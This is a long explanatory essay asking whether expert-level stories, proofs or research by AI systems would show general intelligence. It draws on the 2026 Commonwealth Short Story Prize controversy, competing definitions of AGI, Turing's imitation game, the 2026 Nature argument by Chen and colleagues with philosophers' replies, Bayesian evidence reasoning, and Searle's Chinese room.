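# Would Expert-Level Creative Work or Research Show That an AI Has General Intelligence?

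## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad cognitive ability at about human level. The name distinguishes it from programs that do one job well, such as playing chess. Researchers and companies disagree about what a system must be able to do to count as AGI, and when some announced in 2026 that it had arrived, others denied it. Part of the disagreement is about the stories, pictures, proofs and draft research papers that AI systems now produce, which readers often cannot tell from the work of skilled people. Would producing work of that quality make a system AGI, or at least be good evidence that it is?

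In May 2026, a dispute over a literary prize brought a version of this question to a wide public. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize goes to unpublished fiction from five regions. A team of readers and then a five-judge panel led by the novelist Louise Doughty chose five winners from 7,806 entries, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). Soon after the magazine *Granta* published the winners, readers alleged that a machine had written the Caribbean one, "The Serpent in the Grove". In New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), a heavy user of AI systems says they were certain of this within a few sentences, and cites a detection program, Pangram, that rated the text as entirely AI-written. The story's author denies this and questions the accuracy of such detectors, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’*. Kejera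 (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls the detectors unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. The organisers concede that nobody may ever know, according to ArtsHub's *AI might have just won a literary prize*.

A hypothetical case makes a better test than an allegation that nobody can settle. Suppose someone gives a language model a two-line request, and the model returns a story of three thousand words. Nobody edits the story, and a panel of experienced fiction editors believes a professional wrote it.

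The condition that nobody edits the story matters because otherwise a human collaborator could take the credit. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizes that went to work made with AI, including Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which allows it. In 2026 the organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-created and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI in some way. One winner apparently used it only to invent the name of a disease. Another described the work as closer to choosing than to writing, and a third took raw material from ChatGPT and rewrote it heavily. It is hard to say how much of the skill in those stories was the machine's. The supposed case has no human collaborator, so we can ask what else the system can do, such as whether it could find the flaw in a lease or learn an unfamiliar board game from one explanation.

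### Three claims about expert work

People who argue about such a story tend to conflate three claims. The definition claim is that AGI means the ability to do expert work, so a system that writes at this level has general intelligence by definition. The evidence claim is that general intelligence is something more than the ability to write such a story, but that the story is a strong sign of it. The requirement claim is that a system unable to produce expert work would not be an AGI.

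One can consistently accept the requirement claim and reject the other two. A surgeon must be able to tie a knot, but surgery does not mean tying knots, and a person seen tying one is probably not a surgeon. Similarly, one can hold that any AGI could write the supposed story and that many systems that are not AGI could write it too.

Probability makes the difference between a requirement for general intelligence and evidence of it precise. Let S be the fact that the system wrote the story, and G the hypothesis that it has general intelligence. The strength of S as evidence for G is P(S | G) divided by P(S | not G). This ratio compares how likely the story is if the system has general intelligence with how likely it is if the system lacks it. Anyone who accepts the requirement claim puts P(S | G) close to 1, so the strength of the evidence depends on P(S | not G), which the claim leaves open.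 Suppose an observer starts with a 10% credence in G. If only one in a hundred systems without general intelligence could have written the story, reading it should raise that credence to about 92%. If half of them could have, it should rise only to about 18%. These figures are invented, but real observers disagree in the same way about how likely a system without general intelligence is to write such a story.

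The requirement claim can also be disputed. Most adults could not write a story that a prize panel would choose, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. If AGI means matching a typical adult, a system could qualify and still write badly. The claim is plausible only if AGI means matching skilled people in each field.

### How a language model learns to write

Whether a system without general intelligence could write the story depends partly on how developers build such systems. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run it over an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words and parts of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "She locked the door and put the key in her", it might give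 "pocket" 40% and "bag" 25%. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens the network comes to reproduce the regularities of the text, including spelling, grammar, facts, the pace of a thriller and the kind of last line common in literary stories. To write, it picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

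A network at that stage continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that follow. Mid-training continues the process on more carefully selected material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the network on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers then usually wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies it with instructions, memory and tools. A harness might have the model draft a story, criticise the draft and revise it.

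If some of the scores came from people who said which of two pieces they preferred, the developers were training the model partly for readers' approval, so that approval is a less independent check on the hypothetical story than it would be on a human writer's work. The training text may also contain a great deal of work of the same kind. *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth prize every year from 2012 to 2026, and a model trained on text from the web may have had many of them in its data, along with a large number of other stories. Telegraph India's *To be, or not to be* describes a survey of 258 published novelists for a Cambridge research centre. Many of them said that developers had trained language models on their work without permission, though few of them can have been in a position to check.

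This doesn't make the story a copy, since every sentence in it may be new, and human novelists have also read a great many novels. But the training history increases the denominator of the fraction. A system could become very good at fiction through exposure to fiction, without necessarily being good with leases or board games. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from the AI company Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask for private test questions for a related reason. If a system has already met the solutions or strategies for a test, they argue, success on it is unlikely to indicate general intelligence. The short story can't be kept private in this way because so many examples of the form are already public.

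### Output, expert level and competence

Generative output is a finished product that an AI makes, such as a story, picture, proof, program or research paper. Burnell and colleagues list producing outputs as one of ten mental faculties, alongside others like memory and attention, which suggests that a finished product may not show many of the other faculties.

Output is at expert level when it is as good as the work of skilled practitioners, as judged by a stated test or by stated judges. The judges need to be stated because they can disagree. The Commonwealth panel thought "The Serpent in the Grove" the best entry from its region, but the columnist in The Straits Times, who has also judged literary prizes, found it a failure and laughed at its similes. A proof may be checkable mechanically, but fiction can only be judged by readers, so a claim that a story is at expert level has no definite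 meaning unless it names those readers. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that people commonly require creative work to be both novel and of high quality, but that quality is hard to judge when the features of a work are entirely new.

Output is indistinguishable from human work when judges who do not know the source identify it no better than chance. The result applies only to those judges under those conditions, and it takes a fair number of trials to establish. Someone who guesses at ten stories, each equally likely to be human or machine-made, will get seven or more right about one time in six. The Commonwealth judges had not been asked to look for machine-written work, and entrants had to confirm that the work was their own. So even if the allegation were true, the prize would show that the judges liked the story, but not whether they could have identified its source. The writer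 in ArtsHub saw no sign of a machine in the prose, while the writer in New Statesman recognised signs of one almost at once.

Performing at expert level is also different from being indistinguishable from a human. A clumsy machine-made story may pass for the work of a human amateur, while a chess engine plays far above any human expert and may be recognizable as a machine for that reason.

The most important distinction in this debate is between performance and competence. Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion, and competence is the underlying ability that people take the performance to show. A student who has memorised the answers to an exam performs well without the competence. A system can also fail at something it is able to do, perhaps because someone worded the request badly.

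Moving from the hypothetical story to general intelligence takes two inferences about competence. The first is from this story to an ability to write stories. Supporting it requires more stories, on subjects that users did not choose to suit the model, and an honest count of the failures. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a complex task. Selection can also mislead, because a reader who sees only the best of a hundred attempts learns little about the rest. Kamome Ashizawa, whom Yu lists as a 2022 Hoshi prizewinner, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and the winning story was mostly Ashizawa's own writing.

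The remaining inference, from an ability to write stories to other abilities, is the harder one. With people, we make it without thinking. Someone who writes a fine story can almost certainly also follow an argument, keep an appointment and learn a card game. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, though they dispute why. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, argues that the inference does not automatically carry over to machines. A machine with a human-level score on a bar exam need not be able to do what a person with that score could do, and the exam cannot distinguish flexible ability from the repetition of training data. She was discussing standardised tests, but her point also applies to stories,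 since in both cases we expect other abilities to accompany the performance because of our experience with people. They may do so in some AI systems, but someone would have to show it.

### Where the term AGI came from

How much has to be shown depends on what AGI means, and the people who introduced the term did not all use it for the same purpose. The earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that automated production would let rival states build up weapons at enormous speed. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and could do the work of a human mind at almost every stage of "industrial or military operations". His examples include running a mine, piloting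 an airplane and planning a battle, and he does not mention writing fiction. He added that such systems need not be conscious, or have any competence irrelevant to their application. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a standard for human work in general than it was.

Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, proposed the term in 2001 without knowing that Gubrud had already used it. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book at the time. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so" and recalls that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but had doubts about the word "general", since no real system will be good at every kind of problem.

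The book appeared as Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial general intelligence*, and its definition sets more requirements for the system's internal workings than Gubrud's does. An AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers created it. The introductory chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, makes learning a condition of any kind of intelligence. They accepted success in Turing's imitation game, in which a program tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, as sufficient but not necessary for AGI. They contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning success in one specialised area, such as medical diagnosis or proving mathematical theorems. Expert work in a single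 field was therefore close to what they meant by narrow AI. A present-day language model does not fit neatly into that category, because the system that writes a story can also answer questions about law and chemistry.

OpenAI's charter introduced a different standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web reported on the charter in April 2018, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

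Goertzel and Pennachin's definition explicitly includes learning. Gubrud's includes it only through the word "acquire", and OpenAI's leaves it out. Autonomy appears in Goertzel and Pennachin's definition and in OpenAI's. It does not appear in Gubrud's, although the fully automated war machine he feared would have been highly autonomous. None of the three definitions mentions a finished product such as a story or a proof. OpenAI's comes closest, because one can judge most paid work by its results.

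All of these definitions require breadth, so a single story, however good, satisfies none of them. OpenAI's definition covers only "most" valuable work, so a system could meet it and still be hopeless at fiction, in which case even the requirement claim fails for stories. But a system that, with little supervision, produced better work than people do across most of the paid economy would be an AGI by OpenAI's definition, whatever its other abilities.

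## The view that expert work across many fields is enough

Writing one story doesn't meet any of these definitions, but a model that can write one can often also draft a contract, solve competition mathematics and debug a program. Some researchers think that expert work across many fields shows general intelligence, and that current systems already do enough of it. They think we can judge this without first settling what goes on inside the machine. The argument goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that we judge machines by how they behave.

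### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They type their replies to hide their voices. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's place, and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version most people know, the interrogator talks to one computer and one human and has to pick out the computer.

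Turing proposed his test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?". Answering that question directly would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixed those definitions, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he thought absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes him calling the original question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. His test avoids the problem of definitions because people can agree on how often the interrogator went wrong even if they disagree about what thinking is.

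According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing treated doing well at the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play badly. In a 1952 radio broadcast quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing" inside his head.

Philosophers disagree about why success in Turing's imitation game should show that a machine thinks. Behaviourists say that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. James Moor argued in 1976 that the game is an inductive test, so passing a rigorous version would be good evidence of intelligence. On a third reading, whether a machine thinks depends partly on whether we respond to it as a thinker. Moor's reading is the easiest to extend to stories and proofs, because it treats performance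 as evidence, which can be stronger or weaker.

Turing's game is also much broader than a literary competition, because the interrogator can raise almost any subject and press a player whose answer sounds evasive. The judges of the Commonwealth prize could not ask their winner to explain a simile or add two numbers. So someone can accept Turing's test and still think that a finished story shows rather little about its author's intelligence.

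### An early claim that AGI had arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an executive at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, claimed that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers far outdo it. They based their claim on the models' generality, which they found in five respects: the topics a model can discuss, the tasks it can do, the kinds of input it can handle, the languages it knows, and its ability to take up a new task from a description or a few examples. They thought the last especially important because it lets a model do things its designers never anticipated.

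They said the models perform competently at nearly any information task that people can do, provided the task can be posed and answered in words and has "quantifiable performance". Fiction fits that last condition badly. They were also more cautious about expert results than their title suggests. Like Mitchell, they thought passing a law exam shows less about a model than about a person. Their reason was that developers often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on the exam. They said the models of the time were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors. They also warned that people naturally assume fluent, grammatical text comes from an intelligent source, which is a reason for caution about a well-written story.

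### The 2026 argument in *Nature*

The fullest statement of the view is Chen, Belkin and colleagues' *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. They conclude that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Philosophers debated the piece on two blogs. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Martin Peterson found it fairly convincing but noted that it is a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper.

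Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they take breadth to mean ability in several domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth to mean strong rather than superficial performance in them. They set no exact threshold, since they think any would be arbitrary. Humans are clear cases of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic.

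They then reject four supposed requirements for general intelligence. A system need not be perfect, because even specialists have gaps in their knowledge and make mistakes. It need not be universal, because no person can do every cognitive task or control eight arms independently as an octopus can. It need not resemble a human, because the brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture. It also doesn't need superintelligence, meaning ability beyond the human level, which Chen thinks people often confuse with general intelligence. Chen says that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

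As far as these four points go, comparing a model with an individual person is fair, but the two have different resources. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, points out that a model has vast data and memory available. We would expect a person with similar resources to perform at least as well, so a model may need less intelligence than an ordinary candidate to get the same exam result.

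### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, and its evidence includes experiments in which judges mistook a model for a person. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, useful help with research, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say that the best models already meet the first two levels and need not meet the third to count as generally intelligent, because very few humans do.

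Creative work thus appears twice, as one of the domains that make up breadth and as an item at the expert level. The expert level requires only competent creative work, which is a lower standard than a gold medal, and a story good enough to win a prize would exceed it. Helping a scientist work through a difficult problem counts as expert-level research, while a discovery on the scale of relativity would count as superhuman.

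Chen and his co-authors write, in a line quoted by Daily Nous, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". Their reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best account for what one has observed. We judge other people this way. Without looking inside a colleague's head, we hear her argue, watch her solve problems and conclude that she is intelligent, because luck or cheating would explain all this less well. Chen and his co-authors say the same reasoning should apply to machines, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have from language models.

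Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, replies on Daily Nous that the difference in treatment need not be a bias, because good reasoning uses all the information available. When a person answers well, we also know that the answer came from a human brain, and perhaps that the person had no phone to consult. He compares the case to fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something grew, but it would not be enough if many people had spent years making objects that resemble fruit.

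Maudlin is right that the same performance can support different conclusions about different performers. But whether the inference fails for language models depends on how well the rival explanations account for everything the models do, and on what Chen and his co-authors are inferring. If AGI is the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks, they are inferring from the tasks people have tried to the tasks nobody has tried yet. A machine that works very differently from a brain could still do all of them. Maudlin rejects this definition because he thinks intelligence also depends on how a system gets its answers, and his example is an enormous table of stored replies.

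### Recombining the training data

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and his co-authors answer that models have solved new, unpublished mathematics problems. If critics ask for revolutionary discoveries instead, they are asking more of models than they would of a person.

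A contributor to Leiter Reports asks whether such solutions contain new techniques or only apply known ones to similar problems. Another cites an early 2026 paper on AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and says they fall somewhere in between but closer to applying known techniques. This is still enough to refute the claim that models must fail on any new problem. Most working mathematicians also rely mainly on techniques that others invented.

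A more technical version of the criticism is that models can interpolate but not extrapolate. A system interpolates when a new case lies within the range of its training cases, and extrapolates when the case lies outside it. If the cases have one measured feature and the training cases are at 2 and 10, a case at 5 is inside the range and a case at 14 is outside. But text has many features. Suppose that a new passage has a 95% chance of falling within the training range on each feature, and that the features are independent. With 100 features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. By this standard, a model extrapolates on almost every new passage. A contributor to the same discussion makes the general point, citing work by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others. Another contributor believes that models only interpolate, but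 concedes that most of what humans do, including in science, is interpolation too.

So the criticism doesn't prove that models lack general intelligence. But, as noted earlier, a model's skill at fiction may come from exposure to fiction and not extend to other tasks.

### World models

Another objection is that language models represent only text about the physical world, not the world itself. Chen and his co-authors reply that a world model "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed" (quoted by a reader on Daily Nous). A system has such a model of candles if it can say what happens to a lit candle when someone puts a jar over it, and what happens if the jar has a hole in the top.

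This has the advantage of making the objection testable, but it also means the reply assumes that correct predictions are enough for genuine understanding, which some critics deny. Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that the reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone follows rules for producing correct Chinese answers without understanding Chinese.

Even if we accept the definition, a few correct answers don't show much, because the training text may describe the same situations. The answers have to stay correct when the situation changes in unfamiliar ways. Contributors to Leiter Reports discuss a possible failure. The statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts, and they drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random. Another contributor thought this was probably an engineering problem in how developers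 had joined image systems to language models, and expected them to fix it within one to three years. The mislabeling is weak evidence against a world model, since a system that mislabels a drawing may still be able to say in words where a possum's ears are.

The second example is more relevant to expert work. According to a contributor, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The proposed reason is that models learn from written opinions, whereas judges, especially on appeal, often decide partly on grounds they do not write down. If so, a model could draft a judgment that a lawyer would take for a judge's and still predict court decisions poorly.

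### Agency

Chen and his co-authors concede that the models of early 2026 did not form independent goals or start work unprompted. Even coding agents, which can write and correct software over many steps, typically acted only when a user gave them a task. But Chen and his co-authors argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility instead.

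On Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that this overlooks a plausible account of general intelligence. Perhaps a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one domain in another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example shows only that we would call an accurate oracle intelligent, and since a system can be intelligent without being generally intelligent, the example doesn't show that this account is wrong.

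The oracle example is a persuasive argument that general intelligence doesn't require starting work without a request, which a cautious developer might deliberately prevent. Deciding what to do next once a project is under way, including noticing that the original question was a bad one, is a different ability. It is a cognitive task that expert researchers do constantly. A system that could answer any question but never recognised which questions were worth asking would lack part of what makes a good researcher, even by the task-based definition Chen and his co-authors begin with. By OpenAI's definition, which requires high autonomy, the oracle would not be an AGI.

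### Bodies

Chen and his co-authors use counterexamples to answer the objection that general intelligence needs a body. People would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and communicated by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

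The Hawking example shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but because Hawking grew up able to move, it doesn't show that a system could acquire general intelligence without ever having had a body. Conner adds that Hawking received feedback from his surroundings and adapted to it all his life, which is what people who think bodies matter usually mean a system needs to do. Daniel Story also finds an inconsistency between the definition of general intelligence and the example of the alien on the radio. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, and controlling one's movements is one of them, the alien may be intelligent without meeting the definition. Chen and his co-authors could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows this exception, but then they would need to say which exceptions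 are allowed.

The strongest argument that general intelligence requires a body concerns learning. The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that text leaves out the ordinary knowledge its writers assume everybody shares. An agent that only observes typically learns which things go together, while one that acts can test what causes what. Yet the chapter adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning causal models. The argument is therefore a reason to expect particular gaps in a language model's abilities, but researchers would have to test for them.

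### Errors and slow learning

Language models also make confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Chen and his co-authors note that humans have false memories and biases, often assert them confidently, and still count as intelligent. A reader on Daily Nous sees a difference, because a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out and her errors would probably match her warnings, whereas he finds a language model's errors completely unpredictable. "Completely" is too strong without measurements, but he makes the right comparison. It matters for expert work whether a system knows when to doubt itself, and the fact that humans also err does not show whether language models do.

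Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but the two masters might differ a great deal in how quickly they would learn another game. This difference matters to anyone who, like Goertzel and Pennachin, counts the ability to learn as part of general intelligence. The philosopher Elisa Freschi takes the difference in data as a sign that the child recognises a pattern while the model relies on quantity. Such a difference could exist without showing up in any finished piece of work.

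### What the AAAI survey asked

Chen and his co-authors know they are in a minority and cite a survey done for the AAAI report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling existing approaches would produce AGI. Scaling means using more computing power, more data and larger networks.

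The question was whether scaling existing systems was likely to produce AGI. Respondents were not asked whether those systems already had general intelligence, although anyone who thought so would hardly have called AGI an unlikely result of scaling them. They were also not asked whether expert work in many fields would be good evidence of general intelligence. A respondent could think it would be excellent evidence but doubt that scaling would ever produce such work.

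Press reports made the result look more specific than it was. The Decoder's headline is about language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches. Fortune (2025) reported the survey as support for LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. The Decoder also notes that the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it. Two people who answered "unlikely" may therefore have been thinking of different things, perhaps a robot that does housework and software that does office work.

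The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, and two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, with just over 55% answering those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, warns that this kind of self-selection can bias results. The 76% is best read as the view of people who chose to answer the questions on AGI. They answered no later than early 2025, about a year before the *Nature* comment, so their answers don't reflect the models released in between.

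Another AAAI result suggests a reason for the doubt. About 62% of respondents said that at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that it works on explicit symbols by logical rules. Language models are not built that way. Someone with this opinion could see many good proofs by language models and still expect the approach to reach a limit. But some experts disagreed. Norvig, who had declared in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI were already here, contributed to the report's chapter on the subject.

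### How far the work should change our minds

Odds make it easier to see where the two sides disagree. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, which is a probability of 20%. To take account of new evidence, we multiply the odds by the ratio introduced earlier:

new odds = old odds × P(S | G) / P(S | not G)

To illustrate, suppose two readers both start with odds of 1 to 4 that a system has general intelligence, then see a collection of its expert work, including stories, proofs and programs. The first thinks a system with general intelligence is ten times as likely to produce the collection as a system without it, so her odds rise to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. The second thinks it is only 1.5 times as likely, so his odds rise to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. Although they started with the same odds and saw the same work, only the first now thinks the system probably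 has general intelligence.

Suppose both readers think that 90% of systems with general intelligence would produce such work. The first reader's ratio of ten then means that 9% of systems without general intelligence would also produce it, and the second reader's ratio of 1.5 means that 60% would. So they disagree mainly about what a system without general intelligence could do. Training on similar work could enable such a system to produce the same output, whether the task is solving olympiad problems or writing stories.

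Breadth is supposed to answer this worry, since a trick that works for fiction should not also work for chemistry. If work in each of five fields had a ratio of only 1.5, and the five results were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the power of five, or about 7.6. The second reader's odds would rise from 1:4 to about 1.9:1, a probability of roughly 65%. But the results may not be independent. If developers trained the same network on large amounts of expert work in all five fields, that training would explain all five successes. A reader who knows about the training and has seen the first success should find the others less surprising, even in a system without general intelligence, so each should raise the odds by less.

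This is why the reply about unpublished mathematics is the most important one Chen and his co-authors make. A model that solves a problem whose solution was never in its training data at least did not copy the answer. The reply about Hawking has no such effect on the ratio, because it concerns what general intelligence requires. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's emphasis on new tasks helps in the same way as the unpublished problems. A reader who doubts that a model's story shows much can explain the rules of a newly invented game to the model and see how well it plays.

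## The view that it matters how the work was produced

Some critics would not be convinced even if the model played the new game well. They think a machine can show every outward sign of intelligence without being intelligent, so they want to know how it produced its work and whether it understood or felt anything while doing so. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson was an early critic of this kind. His lecture *The mind of mechanical man* (1949) compared the new electronic computers with the brain.

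### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson would accept that a machine equals a brain only when it could compose a concerto or write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the poem. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though it could signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

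Turing quoted this passage a year later, in the paper that introduced the imitation game. He replied that if one can be certain a machine thinks only by being the machine and feeling oneself think, the same is true of other people. This leads to solipsism, the position that one can be sure only of one's own mind. In practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game as a test rather than become a solipsist.

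The reply works against someone who demands certainty, but less well against someone who only wants good evidence because, as Maudlin said about intelligence, we know more about people than just how they behave. Each of us knows from our own case that one human brain comes with feelings. That gives us a reason to think that people with similar brains have feelings too, but not that a machine with valves does.

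Turing's second and better reply was to propose an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well in its line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

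An editor could question the model about the hypothetical story in the same way. She might ask why the narrator lies to her sister, or request a version in which the sister is guilty and every earlier clue still fits. Good answers would make it less likely that the model had only put together familiar pieces. They wouldn't show that it felt anything, and Turing did not say they would. He granted that consciousness is somewhat mysterious, but he didn't think we had to solve that mystery before asking how well a machine could play his game.

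### Process, understanding and experience

Jefferson's sentence combines three demands. The first, about process, is that the machine should reach its result in a suitable way, for instance by working out a sum instead of copying the answer. The second, about understanding, is that it should grasp what its words mean. The third, about experience, is that it should feel like something to be the machine, as it feels like something to be in pain.

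Following the right procedure, understanding, and feeling don't always occur together. A clerk can follow the right procedure for calculating a tax without understanding what the tax is for. A dog presumably feels pain but can't understand a sonnet. It is more controversial whether anything could understand without feeling, since some philosophers think real understanding requires consciousness.

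In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber contrasts having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A boy who coughs and complains may be faking, because a cold depends on a hidden cause. But if someone has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is faking fluency, because being fluent is being able to talk like that. People who define AGI by tasks think general intelligence is like fluency, while people who demand the right process think it is like a cold. Experience seems to be more like a cold, since one can imagine a machine that reports grief in all the right circumstances without feeling any.

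Most definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do, so they don't settle whether it has experiences or moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for its own sake. A system might do almost every cognitive task that people can and feel nothing, or have feelings and be bad at most tasks. Many philosophers think that moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, which a mouse probably has and which a test of contract drafting wouldn't detect. So if Chen and his co-authors are right that current models are AGI, it doesn't follow that deleting one would wrong it. Proof that a model feels nothing also wouldn't show that it can't do a lawyer's job.

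Some critics who care about process agree that experience is a separate matter. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, reject performance-based definitions of AGI, but they define it in a way that doesn't depend on consciousness. They say a system mimics an ability when it reproduces the outward signs without the mechanism the ability is ordinarily thought to require. They also distinguish human-like intelligence, which uses processes similar to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours. A system could have either without the other.

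Their best argument is that a test score reflects both what someone is able to learn and what she happens to have come across. We don't think an adult unintelligent for failing a test on a subject she has never met. For a language model, nobody outside the company that built it can separate the two. But private test questions, which Burnell and colleagues ask for, would reduce this worry, and people can write them without inspecting the mechanism. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also complain that a definition based on performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. That may be true, but a definition can be correct without giving such guidance, just as "able to run a mile in four minutes" can define an ability without explaining how to train for it.

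### The Chinese room

The most famous argument that performance is not enough comes from Searle (1980), *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. The philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a large book of rules. People outside pass him messages in Chinese. He finds the characters in the book by their shapes, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The people outside can't distinguish his replies from a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the messages nor his replies. A computer running a program also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

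Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he relied on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, isn't sufficient for semantics, the meaning of the symbols. He concluded that any mechanism whose states are really about something must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, though it needn't be a brain, and that a program alone can't provide those powers.

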